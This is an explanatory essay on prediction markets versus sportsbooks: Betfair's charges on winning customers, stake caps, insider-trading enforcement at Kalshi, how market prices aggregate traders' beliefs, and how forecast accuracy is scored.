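Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, argues that a sportsbook blocks customers who win because "those winnings are coming from the business model". NBC Sports' *Kalshi CEO outlines the difference between prediction markets and sportsbooks* goes further and claims that on prediction markets "no one is turned away".

Mansour overstates how often bookmakers block winners, since British figures imply that they had restricted only about 8% of profitable accounts. He is right that an exchange has less reason to block them, but it may still have some. A customer who wins steadily and pays little commission takes money that other customers would otherwise have kept betting with. In 2008, Betfair decided that such customers were paying too little.

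### Betfair's charge on its winners

Betfair announced its "premium charge" on September 8, 2008. According to *The Distribution of Information in Speculative Markets* (Brown, 2014), it applied to customers who were ahead overall, had bet on more than 250 events, and had paid less than 20% of their profits in commission. These customers had to pay the difference. *Betfair faces criticism for massive rise in charges* (Cobb, 2008) reports that successful bettors had been paying around 5%. Betfair had advertised that winners were welcome, and one bettor told the Guardian that the slogan should now be "where winners get screwed". Betfair stressed that fewer than 0.5% of its customers would be affected.

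The most consistent winners had been paying the smallest share of their profit in commission, because Betfair charges commission on a customer's net winnings in each market and nothing on losses. Suppose two customers each make £2,000 over 100 markets, with commission at 5%. The first wins £100 on 60 markets and loses £100 on 40, so he pays £300 on £6,000 of winnings, or 15% of his profit. The second wins £25 on 90 markets and loses £25 on ten, so he pays £112.50 on £2,250 of winnings, or 5.6% of his profit. The new rule raised both totals to £400, which cost the first customer another £100 and the second another £287.50.

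The second record is typical of someone who backs a horse and then lays it at shorter odds before the race, taking a small profit whatever the result. Many customers who paid the charge used software to do this. Andrew Black, Betfair's co-founder, wrote on his blog that automated traders were "collectively costing us millions each year" in running costs. He later removed the post, but a racing forum user called Seagull had copied it.

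In June 2011, Betfair added a higher charge for customers who had made more than £250,000, had bet in more than 1,000 markets and had paid less than 40% of their profits in commission. The rate on their future profits depended on how much commission they had been paying:

| Commission already paid, as a share of profits | Charge on future profits |
|---|---|
| More than 10% | 40% |
| 5% to 10% | 50% |
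| Less than 5% | 60% |

Betfair wanted the charge to apply to skilled customers rather than lucky ones, so it ignored any market that had produced more than half of a customer's profits. It expected about 0.1% of its 3.8 million registered users, or 3,800 people, to pay the charge.

Brown illustrates the effect with a race at Southwell in March 2012. The favourite's odds were 2.17 on Betfair, 2.10 on Betdaq, a smaller exchange, and 2.00 at the bookmaker William Hill. A winning £1 bet made a profit of £1 at William Hill, about £1.07 on Betdaq after commission, and about 45p on Betfair for someone paying the top rate. Brown notes that the example is extreme because losses on other races would reduce the charge.

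Another forum user, Librettist, posted a press report containing Betfair's explanation in *Betfair issue lengthy suicide note*. The company claimed that it only broke even on its most profitable users. It said it spent its profits from everyone else on improving the site for heavy traders and on advertising to bring in new customers for them to bet with.

Betfair's advertising costs justify a fee on profits better than the cost of running software for automated traders, which would justify only a fee for each order. A skilled bettor's winnings come mostly from recreational customers whom Betfair has paid to attract, so the charge was in effect a price for access to them. Betfair could set that price high because bookmakers limited skilled bettors and rival exchanges had much less money to bet against.

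Even the top rate reduced a skilled bettor's profit less than a typical bookmaker's limit would. Someone who stakes £1,000 on each of 1,000 bets at odds of 1.91, and wins 55% of them, can expect to make £50,500. A 60% charge leaves £20,200. If a bookmaker instead cuts the customer's maximum bet to £50, the expected profit over the same 1,000 bets falls to £2,525.

Betfair dropped the premium charge in January 2025 and replaced it with an "Expert Fee", which depends on gross profit over the past 52 weeks instead of the life of the account. Customers pay nothing extra below £25,000, 20% between £25,000 and £100,000, and 40% above that, according to Racing Post's *Betfair to introduce new commission system for 2025 as premium charge is dropped*. Betfair said that half of those who had been paying extra would stop doing so. The amount traded on British races had fallen every year since 2016,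 and the company's managing director described the change as part of an effort to build liquidity, some of which came from offers posted by its most successful customers.

### Did the odds get worse?

Brown used the 2011 charge to study what happens to a market's forecasts when its best forecasters have a strong reason to leave. He collected the odds at the start of 11,307 horse races in Britain and Ireland during 2011, 5,268 of them run before June 20 and 6,039 after. Some races are harder to predict than others, so he compared Betfair's odds with bookmakers' odds on the same races.

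He first checked whether any informed bettors had left. If they had, the people posting offers on Betfair would lose less to them and could offer longer odds, as in Glosten and Milgrom's model. Betfair's average odds, measured as the profit on a winning £1 bet, rose from 49 to 55, while the bookmakers' average rose only from 20.2 to 20.4.

The increase in average odds is weaker evidence than it looks. The median odds on Betfair were 14 in both periods, so the increase came from extreme longshots, some at odds of 999. Lengthening a horse's odds from 300 to 500 raises the average a lot but lowers the horse's implied probability by about a tenth of a percentage point. Brown's test therefore suggests that some informed bettors left, but it doesn't show how many.

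He measured forecasting with a pseudo-R², a score of how well the odds explain which horses won. It runs from 0, for odds that don't help at all, to 1, for odds that pick out every winner.

| | Before June 20, 2011 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betfair | 0.145 | 0.138 | −0.007 |
| Bookmakers | 0.133 | 0.128 | −0.005 |

Betfair's accuracy score fell by 0.7 percentage points and the bookmakers' by 0.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. A second measure of accuracy fell slightly less on Betfair than at the bookmakers. Brown concludes that most of the information in the market had come from the many bettors who didn't pay the charge.

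The study rules out a collapse in accuracy, but it could have missed a moderate loss. Betfair's lead over the bookmakers shrank from 1.23 to 1.06 points, or by about 13%, and the confidence interval around each score is about 1.7 points wide. Brown considers these intervals narrow, but they are ten times as wide as the change in Betfair's lead. Some of the noise cancels out because both sets of odds cover the same races.

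Other problems also push towards finding no effect. Charged bettors still kept 40% of their profits, so nobody had to leave. Arbitrage bettors may have kept Betfair's odds in line with prices elsewhere, although, as Brown points out, commission and rapid price changes limit this. The comparison group may not have been independent either. If bookmakers were watching Betfair when they set their odds, lost information on the exchange would have made both forecasts worse, and part of the damage would have looked as if the races were harder to predict.

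The charge's start date is also in doubt. Brown uses June 20, but Horse Racing Nation's *Betfair to charge big bettors more* gives July 18. If the later date is right, the first four of his 27 weeks came before anyone paid the charge. He also tested 5,340 races from December 2011 to June 2012, well after either date, and again found almost no change relative to the bookmakers.

On weekends, Betfair's score rose by 0.4 points while the bookmakers' fell by 0.5, though this result was not statistically significant. Brown suggests that ordinary bettors, who have more time on weekends, may put more effort into studying races when they are less likely to be betting against an expert.

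### Charges and caps that apply to everyone

An exchange can also discourage a type of trading without singling out anyone. Until January 2026, Polymarket charged no fees in its markets on whether a cryptocurrency's price would rise or fall over the next 15 minutes. Traders with faster data could see the price move and accept offers that makers hadn't yet cancelled. *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that Polymarket introduced its taker fee to stop this. A trader whose speed is worth one cent per contract loses money if the fee is more than a cent. Polymarket paid the fees to makers in daily rebates, according to DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Users Approve Of New Fees On 15-Minute Crypto Markets*. Slower customers pay the fee too, so they bear part of the cost of deterring faster traders.

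Betfair's Australian business charges some heavy traders for a different reason. The racing authority in New South Wales collects a fee from Betfair on every back bet, even if the customer later lays the same horse and ends up with almost no position. A customer who trades in and out all day can therefore cost Betfair more in these fees than they pay in commission, and Betfair recovers the difference through its "Turnover Charge".

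Some open markets limit how much every trader can stake. The Iowa Electronic Markets limit each account to $500. PredictIt, a political prediction market, let each trader put up to $850 into a contract until 2025, when the regulator allowed it to raise the cap to $3,500. Kalshi sets a limit for each market, commonly $25,000 in its early contracts.

These caps apply equally to everyone, but most customers never reach them. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and a trader correctly puts the chance of a payout at 70%, for an expected profit of ten cents per contract before fees. The trader can expect to make about $83 with a $500 limit, $142 with an $850 limit, and $4,167 with a $25,000 limit. Few people would spend a week building a model to make $142. A low cap therefore affects a skilled trader much as a bookmaker's limit does, but the operator doesn't need to identify who is skilled.

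Market makers often get better terms than other traders. Kalshi gives designated market makers the fee discounts, revenue shares and order-cancelling tools described earlier, and has also offered them different position limits. In return, they have obligations such as keeping offers open on both sides of a market. A skilled individual with an ordinary account can still post offers at better prices than theirs, but pays higher fees and has lower position limits.

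Parlays are another exception to the rule that an order book treats everyone alike. Kalshi's market makers price parlays only on request, so they can refuse a trade before it happens. They can certainly refuse by type of bet, for example by never quoting parlays that include an obscure player's statistics.

Market makers could refuse particular people only if they could recognise them, and it is unclear whether a request lets them do that. If it does, they could turn away customers who have beaten them before, as bookmakers do. They would have less power than a bookmaker, though, because the customer could still bet if a single firm quoted a fair price.

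Betfair told Britain's advertising regulator, the ASA, that customers who bet on several races at once were betting against Betfair itself, not against other customers as on an exchange. It charged no commission on these bets but took 5% off the odds on each race, which cuts the return on a winning five-race bet by about 23%. Because Betfair lost money when these bets won, it had the same reason as any bookmaker to dislike winning customers.

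### Where skill ends and inside information begins

Unlike the charges and caps, Kalshi's rules on inside information bar members from trading on an event if they have "material non-public information" about it or can influence its outcome.

Federal law is narrower in one respect. In February 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) advised that trading event contracts can be illegal if the trader has direct or indirect influence over the outcome, or breaks a duty of trust, such as a duty to an employer, by using confidential information (Gibson Dunn, *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users*, 2026). Event contracts on CFTC-regulated exchanges come under the same statute as other derivatives (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*, 2026).

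A duty of trust separates an insider from someone who has done good research. Someone outside an airport who sees that Jeff Bezos's plane hasn't left knows something that other traders don't but, unlike Bezos's assistant, has no duty to keep it secret. Kalshi's rule, read literally, might cover both the observer and the assistant.

The Super Bowl market of February 2026 falls between these cases. The fraternity members who bet that Bezos would stay away traced the tip to his stepson but hadn't heard it from him directly, according to Blockport's *College Super Bowl rumors trigger Kalshi insider reviews*. A student who hears a rumour at third hand seems to owe the Bezos family no duty. At Clemson University, fraternity members bet on a rumour that the actor Mark Wahlberg, whose daughter studies there, would attend. One called it "literally free money", but Wahlberg didn't go. Before the game,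 the two rumours must have looked equally good, and the Clemson bettors were as confident as those with the accurate tip. Kalshi said it was reviewing both markets.

The clearer cases involve people betting on their own work or their own decisions:

| Who | What they traded | Penalty from Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| An editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast | About $4,000 in markets on YouTube | Two-year suspension and a fine of five times the trade |
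| A former candidate for governor of California | His own election | Five-year ban and a fine of ten times the trade |
| George Santos, a former congressman | His own attendance at the State of the Union address | Permanent ban and $71,356 |

Axios' *Kalshi suspends users for violating its prohibition on trading of non-public information* (2026) reported the first two cases, and Next Event Horizon's *Kalshi Banned A Politician Who Bet On Himself* quotes the company's account of the penalties. Neither trader had withdrawn any profit. Kalshi also suspended Matt Klein, a Minnesota state senator who bet $50 that he would win his congressional primary. Klein chairs a committee that oversees sports betting and had co-written a bill to restrict prediction markets, according to Axios' *Kalshi suspends Democratic U.S. House candidate for bet on own primary race* (2026). A $50 bet can hardly have cost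 other traders much, so Kalshi evidently enforces the rule even when the harm is small.

According to Kalshi's *Notice of Settlement of Disciplinary Action* (2026), Santos placed large trades on whether he would attend the speech and then made public statements, some of them false, to move the price. The day before, the market price implied a chance of close to 75% that he would attend, Fortune (2026) reports. Minutes after the speech began, he posted that he had been held up at the airport. Kalshi calculated his profit at $17,839.57 and set the penalty at four times that. Santos called the ban "frivolous nonsense".

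Governments have also brought cases. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the CFTC's first insider-trading complaint about event contracts accused a serving US soldier of using classified intelligence about a military operation to trade on Polymarket. GBH (2026) reports that Israeli authorities arrested several people, and charged two, over Polymarket bets on planned operations in Iran.

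Mansour argues in *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) that transparent trading helps expose insider dealing. The argument has some merit, because an exchange has a record of every trade and Kalshi knows its customers' names. Kalshi told GBH that it had opened 200 investigations in a year, 12 of which were still under way. But the evidence can look the same for an insider, a lucky guesser and a careful researcher.

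In October 2026, for example, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named Katie Zacharia as the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary* (2026). If enough people bet on different names, somebody will pick the right one by luck. To show that a bet was more than luck, the exchange has to find out whom the bettor knows, and a tip passed on in conversation leaves no record on its systems.

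### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Some people would allow insider trading because it makes prices more accurate. In the Bezos market, the fraternity's bets moved the price towards the right answer, which helped anyone using it as a forecast. Glosten and Milgrom's model, in which more informed trading corrects the price faster, supports this view.

The main objection to allowing insiders is that other people stop trading if they expect to lose to them. Brown cites a 1992 model by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty in which banning insiders encourages everyone else to gather information, because they no longer compete with someone who already knows the answer. A ban therefore removes insiders' information but adds outsiders' research, and its net effect on accuracy depends on how much outsiders could find out. Thousands of people can study inflation, so barring a few statisticians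 with early access to the figures makes the forecast only a little less accurate until shortly before publication. Hardly anyone outside the family can research whether Bezos will attend a football game, so without insiders the price is mostly guesswork.

So far, insiders don't seem to have driven other traders away from Kalshi, because enough optimists overpay for Yes contracts to keep market makers profitable. That may change if the optimists learn who they are trading against.

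However, a trader who can decide the outcome has a reason to change it. With Yes at 75 cents, a person in Santos's position could buy No for about 25 cents, stay at home and collect $1 per contract. Santos's false statements also made the price a worse forecast, so the argument from accuracy doesn't support that kind of trading. When a market covers military plans, a more accurate price is harmful because the enemy can read it. US senators have introduced a bill to bar federal officials from prediction markets, according to AlienWP.

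The answer also depends on who pays the insiders. A company that runs an internal market with Hanson's formula wants its employees to trade on what they know about a project, and it pays their winnings itself. On Kalshi, insiders' winnings come from other customers, few of whom agreed to pay for a better forecast of something like a celebrity's weekend plans.

Regulators could avoid some of these disputes by keeping such markets off exchanges. In June 2026, the CFTC proposed rules for judging whether a contract is in the public interest, according to PYMNTS's *CFTC Proposes New Rules For What's Allowed on Prediction Markets* (2026). In October, it proposed to write into its rules that it alone, not the states, has authority over contracts on sport, politics and culture, as Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* reports. If it succeeds, the states will have much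 less say over which of these markets exist and who may trade in them.

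## How trades become a probability forecast

Rules about who may trade, and how much, can change a market's forecast, because the price depends on what traders believe and how much money they bet.

### An average weighted by money

The standard benchmark assumes that traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Such a trader dislikes losing half of their money as much as they like doubling it. They bet more when the price looks further from the true probability, but stake everything only if they are certain. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (Gjerstad, 2004) and *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) derive the resulting price.

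Suppose a trader has wealth w, thinks the chance of an event is q, and buys x Yes contracts at price P. The trader will have w + x(1 − P) if the event happens and w − xP if it doesn't, and so chooses x to maximise

q × ln(w + x(1 − P)) + (1 − q) × ln(w − xP)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

x = w(q − P) / (P(1 − P))

A negative x means buying No. The trader buys more when the gap between belief and price is larger, and someone with twice the wealth buys twice as much. Every Yes contract needs a No contract on the other side, so all the traders' x values must add up to zero. That happens only when the sum of w(q − P) over all traders is zero, which means

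P = (sum of w × q) / (sum of w)

So the price is the average belief, with each trader's belief counting in proportion to their money.

For example, suppose one trader has $300 and thinks the chance is 70%, and another has $100 and thinks it is 40%. The price is (300 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.4)/400, or 62.5 cents. The first trader pays $60 for 96 Yes contracts, and the second pays $36 for 96 No contracts.

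If the event happens, the first trader has $336 and the second has $64. The next time the two bet on a similar event, with the same beliefs, the first trader's opinion counts for more and the price is 65.2 cents. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, show that this shift in wealth follows Bayes' rule exactly. Each trader's share of the money changes just as the probability that the trader is right would change in the light of the result. The table shows what happens to the two traders:

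| Results so far | First trader | Second trader | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $100 | 62.5¢ |
| One event, which happened | $336 | $64 | 65.2¢ |
| One event, which didn't happen | $240 | $160 | 58.0¢ |
| Ten events, seven of which happened | $380 | $20 | 68.5¢ |
| Ten events, four of which happened | $122 | $278 | 49.2¢ |

The price moves towards the truth because money moves to whichever trader has been closer to it, not because either trader changes their mind. In real markets this process never finishes, because people who lose their money deposit more or new customers replace them.

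Now suppose the operator bars the first trader. The second trader has nobody to trade with, and the price falls to 40 cents, the only price at which that trader wants to buy neither Yes nor No. A low limit has almost the same effect. If the first trader's stake is capped at $10 instead of the $60 they would have chosen, the price settles at 45.5 cents.

Barring the first trader can make the forecast worse or better, depending on who was right. If the event's real chance is 70%, the ban increases the error from 7.5 percentage points to 30. If the real chance is 40%, the ban removes an error of 22.5 points. Random bans would therefore help the forecast as much as they hurt it on average, but bookmakers mostly restrict people who tend to be right.

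### When the price and the average belief differ

The benchmark depends on how traders choose their stakes. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who are indifferent to risk and so bet their whole budget whenever the price differs from their belief.

At a price of 40 cents, a dollar buys 2.5 Yes contracts or 1.67 No contracts, so the numbers of Yes and No contracts match only if 40% of the money is on Yes and 60% on No. The price therefore shows how much of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 40%, but not how far above. Gjerstad calculates the average belief at the two extremes. It is about 64% if the Yes buyers are certain the event will happen and the No buyers think its chance is just under 40%. It is about 16% if the Yes buyers think the chance is just over 40% and the No buyers are certain the event won't happen.

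Even then, the price gives some information about traders' beliefs. Most traders think the chance is lower than the price when the price is below 50 cents, and higher when it is above 50 cents. At a price of P dollars, the average belief lies between P² and 2P − P², a range centered on the price. The range is wide at 40 cents but narrow near 0 or 100 cents. At 95 cents, it runs from 90% to just under 100%.

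Manski's case is extreme because few people bet everything they have on every small disagreement. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried other attitudes to risk, with beliefs spread over ten percentage points, and found that the price was usually within a point of the average belief. Gjerstad found gaps of less than one cent when traders had typical levels of caution and their beliefs clustered around a single peak. When traders are somewhat bolder than the benchmark, prices are too close to 50 cents, so longshots are overpriced. This could also cause favourite-longshot bias, even if nobody misjudges the odds.

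The price also differs from the share of people who expect the event, because many people can think that a candidate is slightly ahead without anyone being confident. Just before the 2004 US presidential election, polls found that about 62% of people thought George W. Bush was more likely to win than John Kerry, while a contract on a Bush victory cost 55 cents on the exchange Tradesports. Wolfers and Zitzewitz looked for patterns of belief that fit both numbers, assuming that traders thought like the public. In every version they tried, the average estimate of Bush's chance of winning was close to 55%.

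The price depends on what traders believe, so it will be a poor forecast if their beliefs are inaccurate. A market therefore also needs some traders with a reason to find out more than the others know.

### Why informed traders need someone to lose

Suppose Ann has studied a game and thinks the home team has a 65% chance of winning, and Ben offers to sell her a Yes contract at 60 cents. If she knows that Ben is as careful as she is and trades only for profit, his offer is evidence that the chance is below 60%, and she should refuse any price he would accept.

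In 1982, Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this argument, known as the no-trade theorem. If rational traders start from the same assumptions about the world, and everyone knows that the others are rational, private information alone gives them no reason to trade. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), Crane and Strumpf cite the theorem to show that a market can't function unless its traders differ in some way.

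Many serious bettors partly correct for Ann's problem by staking only a fraction of what the log-wealth rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as moving one's belief part of the way to the market price. If everyone moved their belief all the way, nobody would trade. If the $300 trader above bets half as much as the rule recommends at each price, their opinion counts as if they had $150, and the price falls from 62.5 to 58 cents.

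Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a related paradox in 1980. If prices reflected everything that research could uncover, traders could not profit from research, so nobody would do it. But then prices could not reflect what research would uncover. Prices must therefore stay inaccurate enough for traders to recover the cost of their research.

How wrong a price must be to make research worthwhile depends on how much the bettor can stake. Suppose studying a game takes $500 worth of a bettor's time. If they can buy 10,000 contracts near the current price, the work pays for itself when the price is five cents wrong. If they can buy only 1,000, the price has to be 50 cents wrong. A bookmaker's limit or a market's cap on stakes therefore makes the price less informative in two ways, because informed bettors move it less and people have less reason to become informed.

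Informed traders' profits have to come from people who trade for other reasons. Some enjoy betting or want their candidate to win, and some overestimate how much they know. Others use a contract as insurance, like a farmer who buys Yes on a drought. In Kyle's model, more uninformed trading raises the insider's profit without making the price more accurate, but that insider already knows what the share is worth. If traders have to pay for their information, larger profits will persuade more of them to get it.

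*The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* describes a trade-off in keeping uninformed traders out of a market. These traders push prices away from the right value, so a small market without them might forecast better. But without them, informed traders earn less and people collect less information.

Many kinds of traders can be among these losers. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) found that people who bought Polymarket contracts for less than ten cents lost an average of 19 cents per dollar, though a few events with very heavy betting strongly affected that figure. Both experienced and new accounts lost money, and the accounts that focused most on longshots lost no more per dollar than others that bought them.

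### A few good traders or a large crowd

The Iowa market on the 1988 presidential election beat the polls, even though it was open only to members of the University of Iowa and many of its traders let their opinions affect their judgment. In *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992) explained this with what economists now call the marginal-trader hypothesis. The average trader is biased, but the price depends on marginal traders, who are ready to buy or sell when it moves slightly away from what they think is right. If enough of them are unbiased, the other traders' mistakes have little effect on the price.

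A trader with plenty of money and no fear of risk can move the price all the way to their own belief. If the two traders in the earlier example bet as Manski assumed, the price would be 70 cents, matching the first trader's belief. At any lower price, the first trader would want to buy more contracts than the second could afford to sell.

Real traders are averse to risk, which limits how far they will correct a bias. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and 1,000 fans each want to buy 100 Yes contracts at any price up to 70 cents. One unbiased trader could sell them all 100,000 contracts at 61 cents, with an expected profit of $1,000 and a 60% chance of losing $39,000. A trader who follows the log-wealth rule would need about $2.4 million to accept that bet. With $455,000, the same trader would sell that many only once the price reached 65 cents.

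Caps on stakes make correction harder. At 61 cents, selling the contracts takes $39,000, which one firm could put up on Kalshi if its position limit allowed. Under the Iowa markets' $500 limit, it would take 78 unbiased traders. Crane and Strumpf find signs of this problem on PredictIt. In 2016, when PredictIt had an $850 cap, its traders' positions followed their party more closely than Kalshi traders' positions did in 2024.

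Some questions may not attract enough unbiased traders to correct a distorted price. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals, and concludes that a distortion can persist when few informed traders trade against it.

On the rival view, accuracy comes from combining many people's estimates. If 100 people make unbiased estimates with independent errors of about ten percentage points, the error of their average is about one point, even if none is an expert. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the unweighted average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. A market can gain accuracy in the same way when each trader knows something different. For example, one may have seen the pitcher limp while another knows the weather at the ground.

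Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) tested this in a laboratory by giving people different parts of the information needed to calculate an asset's value. Prices from continuous trading were clearly more accurate than the mean or median of individual forecasts. Extra information helped only the best-informed participants.

Brown's study of Betfair's charge on its biggest winners gives weak support to the view that accuracy comes from many traders rather than a few. For many years, the evidence for the opposing view, the marginal-trader hypothesis, was no stronger. Forsythe and colleagues (1999) acknowledged that they had not directly tested whether a few traders were enough.

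### The informed minority on Polymarket

Polymarket's public records allow a more direct test because they show every trade by every account. Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, researchers at London Business School and Yale, used them in *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026), which covers $13.76 billion of trading in 210,322 markets from 2023 to 2025. They found skill in only about 3% of accounts.

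*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes a test that separates skill from luck by randomly switching the direction of each account's trades. The test switches all of an account's trades on one event together, because buying Yes on Trump and No on Harris is effectively one bet. An account counts as skilled if its real profit is higher than in at least 95% of the random versions. An account that made ten equal bets at 50 cents would have to win at least nine to pass, because random guessing would win eight or more about 5.5% of the time.

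| Type of account | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Skilled winners | 3.1% |
| Lucky winners | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | 6.4% |
| Market makers | 0.1% |

A share of 3.1% is weak evidence of skill by itself, because a 5% threshold would let some lucky accounts through even if nobody had any skill. The researchers found stronger evidence when they randomly split the events into two sets. Of the accounts that passed on the first set, 44% also passed on the second, whereas luck alone would have produced about 5%. In other studies, the comparable figure for managers of stock funds is roughly 10%.

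The skilled accounts' trades also predicted the next change in the price and the final outcome. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that these accounts react to news as soon as it arrives and cause most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The other accounts supply most of the trading volume but don't make prices more accurate.

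This is stronger support for the marginal-trader hypothesis than any evidence from Iowa, but the phrase "informed minority" can mislead. The skilled group holds about 54,000 accounts, far more than the number of traders any bookmaker employs, and its members don't all know the same things. They also need the majority to take the other side of their trades, and their profits come from the majority's losses.

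The test doesn't identify the source of an account's skill. Nechepurenko points out that a basketball bettor who reads injury news quickly, someone exploiting price gaps between exchanges, and an official with secret information could all pass. Someone who sold overpriced longshots might pass too. About 35% of the trading volume was on sport and 36% on politics, and the overall result doesn't show whether skilled traders matter equally in both.

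An insider who bets only once can't pass the test for skill. Three accounts bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, just before a secret US operation in January 2026, and the researchers classed them as lucky winners. The researchers also screened for accounts that were opened within a week before an event, traded only on that event, made at least $1,000 and then stopped. They found 1,950, with a median profit of $2,758. These accounts' net buying predicted outcomes, but their trading didn't measurably reduce pricing errors. Some probably belonged to ordinary newcomers who made one good bet.

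*Whether Is Not When* (2026) reports a more sceptical result for Polymarket bets on when something will happen. It estimates that 1.4% to 3.8% of the accounts with enough of these bets had real skill. Yet knowing what they had bought, in addition to the current price, did not help predict whether an event would happen within days. This doesn't show that the skilled accounts were useless, because the price may already have reflected their trades.

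### How a bettor's knowledge reaches a bookmaker

On an open market, informed people change the forecast by trading. A bookmaker that turns them away has to get their knowledge another way or set odds without it.

A bookmaker that accepts skilled bettors' bets learns from them directly, at an expected cost of $90 in the earlier baseball example. This is the fastest way for a bookmaker to learn. The bookmaker also sees who placed each bet, which market makers on an exchange usually don't.

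Other bookmakers can then copy the new odds or buy the estimates behind them. Retail bookmakers that follow Pinnacle benefit from its skilled customers without paying them, but skilled bettors can take the old odds until these bookmakers update theirs. The Grossman–Stiglitz paradox also applies to copying, because if every bookmaker restricted skilled bettors and copied its rivals, the odds would reflect only what the bookmakers' own staff knew.

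Exchange prices are a third, public source. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, compared nine betting platforms during the 2024 US presidential election. Polymarket and Betfair together supplied nearly 85% of the information in prices, according to a standard measure of where lasting price changes begin, and a statistical test ruled out every bookmaker as a price leader. The election favored exchanges because enormous sums were traded on them. A bookmaker has much less to copy on a minor soccer match, where an exchange may have hardly any offers.

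Flutter and DraftKings, which own sportsbooks, now post offers on prediction markets. Their trading teams can therefore learn from the trades of people whom their own sportsbooks have restricted, as well as from the market price. The companies can lose money when one of those people accepts an out-of-date offer.

A bookmaker can also keep a skilled customer's account open with a very low limit and watch their bets. If the customer could stake only $50 on the home team in the baseball example, the bookmaker's expected loss would be $3.63 instead of $72.50, and it would still see which team they preferred. It would learn less about how confident they were, because everyone who liked the home team would stake the same $50.

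However, the customer has little reason to cooperate. Few people will spend hours on a forecast for an expected profit of $3.63, so the good bets are likely to stop. Misleading the bookmaker also becomes cheap. A $50 bet on the wrong side of an even game loses about $1.25 on average, and if the odds move in response, the bettor can take the better price through a friend's account or at another firm that copied the change. Bookmakers don't publish how much weight they give to bets from customers they have limited, so it isn't clear how much these customers' knowledge affects their odds.

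## Whether bookmakers or open markets forecast better

Other things being equal, open markets should forecast better than bookmakers, because they let skilled bettors move the price while many bookmakers turn those bettors away. Researchers test this by comparing both kinds of price with the results of the same events, but a careless comparison can produce a difference in accuracy larger than any real one.

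### How to score a forecast

Suppose a bookmaker offers 1.60 on the home team and 2.40 on the visitors. Removing the margin gives the home team a 60% chance. On an exchange, the best offer to buy Yes is 64 cents and the best offer to sell it is 66 cents, so the midpoint gives 65%. The raw odds and the 66 cents a buyer would pay both include a trading cost, which would distort the forecast.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a bookmaker gives the home team a 0.60 chance of winning, an exchange gives it 0.65, and the team wins, the bookmaker scores (0.60 − 1)², or 0.16, and the exchange does better with (0.65 − 1)², or 0.1225. If the home team loses, the bookmaker does better, scoring 0.36 to the exchange's 0.4225.

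One game therefore shows very little. If the home team's real chance is 65%, the bookmaker's score averages 0.2300 over many such games and the exchange's averages 0.2275. The difference, 0.0025, is the square of the bookmaker's five-point error. Luck affects the scores so much that it would take about 1,460 games, or more than five NFL seasons of 285 games each, to distinguish this difference from chance (two standard errors above zero).

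The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and lower is again better. After a home win, the bookmaker scores 0.511 and the exchange 0.431. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* relates this difference to payouts. With no margin, the bookmaker's 60% corresponds to odds of 1.67, and the exchange's 65% to odds of 1.54. The first odds would pay winners 8.3% more, and the natural logarithm of 1.083 is 0.080, the difference between the two scores.

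The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecast that gives a 99% chance to a team that loses has a log score of 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a forecast of 50%. The same two forecasts have Brier scores of 0.98 and 0.25.

Calibration is a separate test, and it can't show which of two well-calibrated forecasts is more informative. A forecaster who gave every home team a 55% chance would be perfectly calibrated if home teams won 55% of the time, but the forecast wouldn't help tell one game from another. Kalshi nevertheless prefers this test. Its spokesperson Jack Such argued for it when researchers Joshua Clinton and a co-author named Huang criticized prediction markets over their Brier and log scores, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*. Calibration does matter to someone deciding whether a 20-cent contract is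 worth 20 cents.

A Brier score also means little without knowing how hard the questions were. Someone who knew every team's exact chance of winning would average 0.25 on even games, but 0.09 on games where the favourite has a 90% chance. Kalshi published a study of 2.3 million bets on its own platform in August 2026, and Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy* reports that the study found high precision, especially on inflation, unemployment and commodity prices. Without another forecaster's results on the same questions, such a study can't show that Kalshi forecasts better than anyone else.

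Finally, the two prices have to come from the same moment. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (2026) finds that in Kalshi's contracts on 1,438 professional basketball games, the last price before the game was more accurate than the price 24 hours earlier. Comparing a bookmaker's closing odds with an exchange price from the day before would therefore favour the bookmaker, even if their prices had matched throughout.

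### Early results from Betfair

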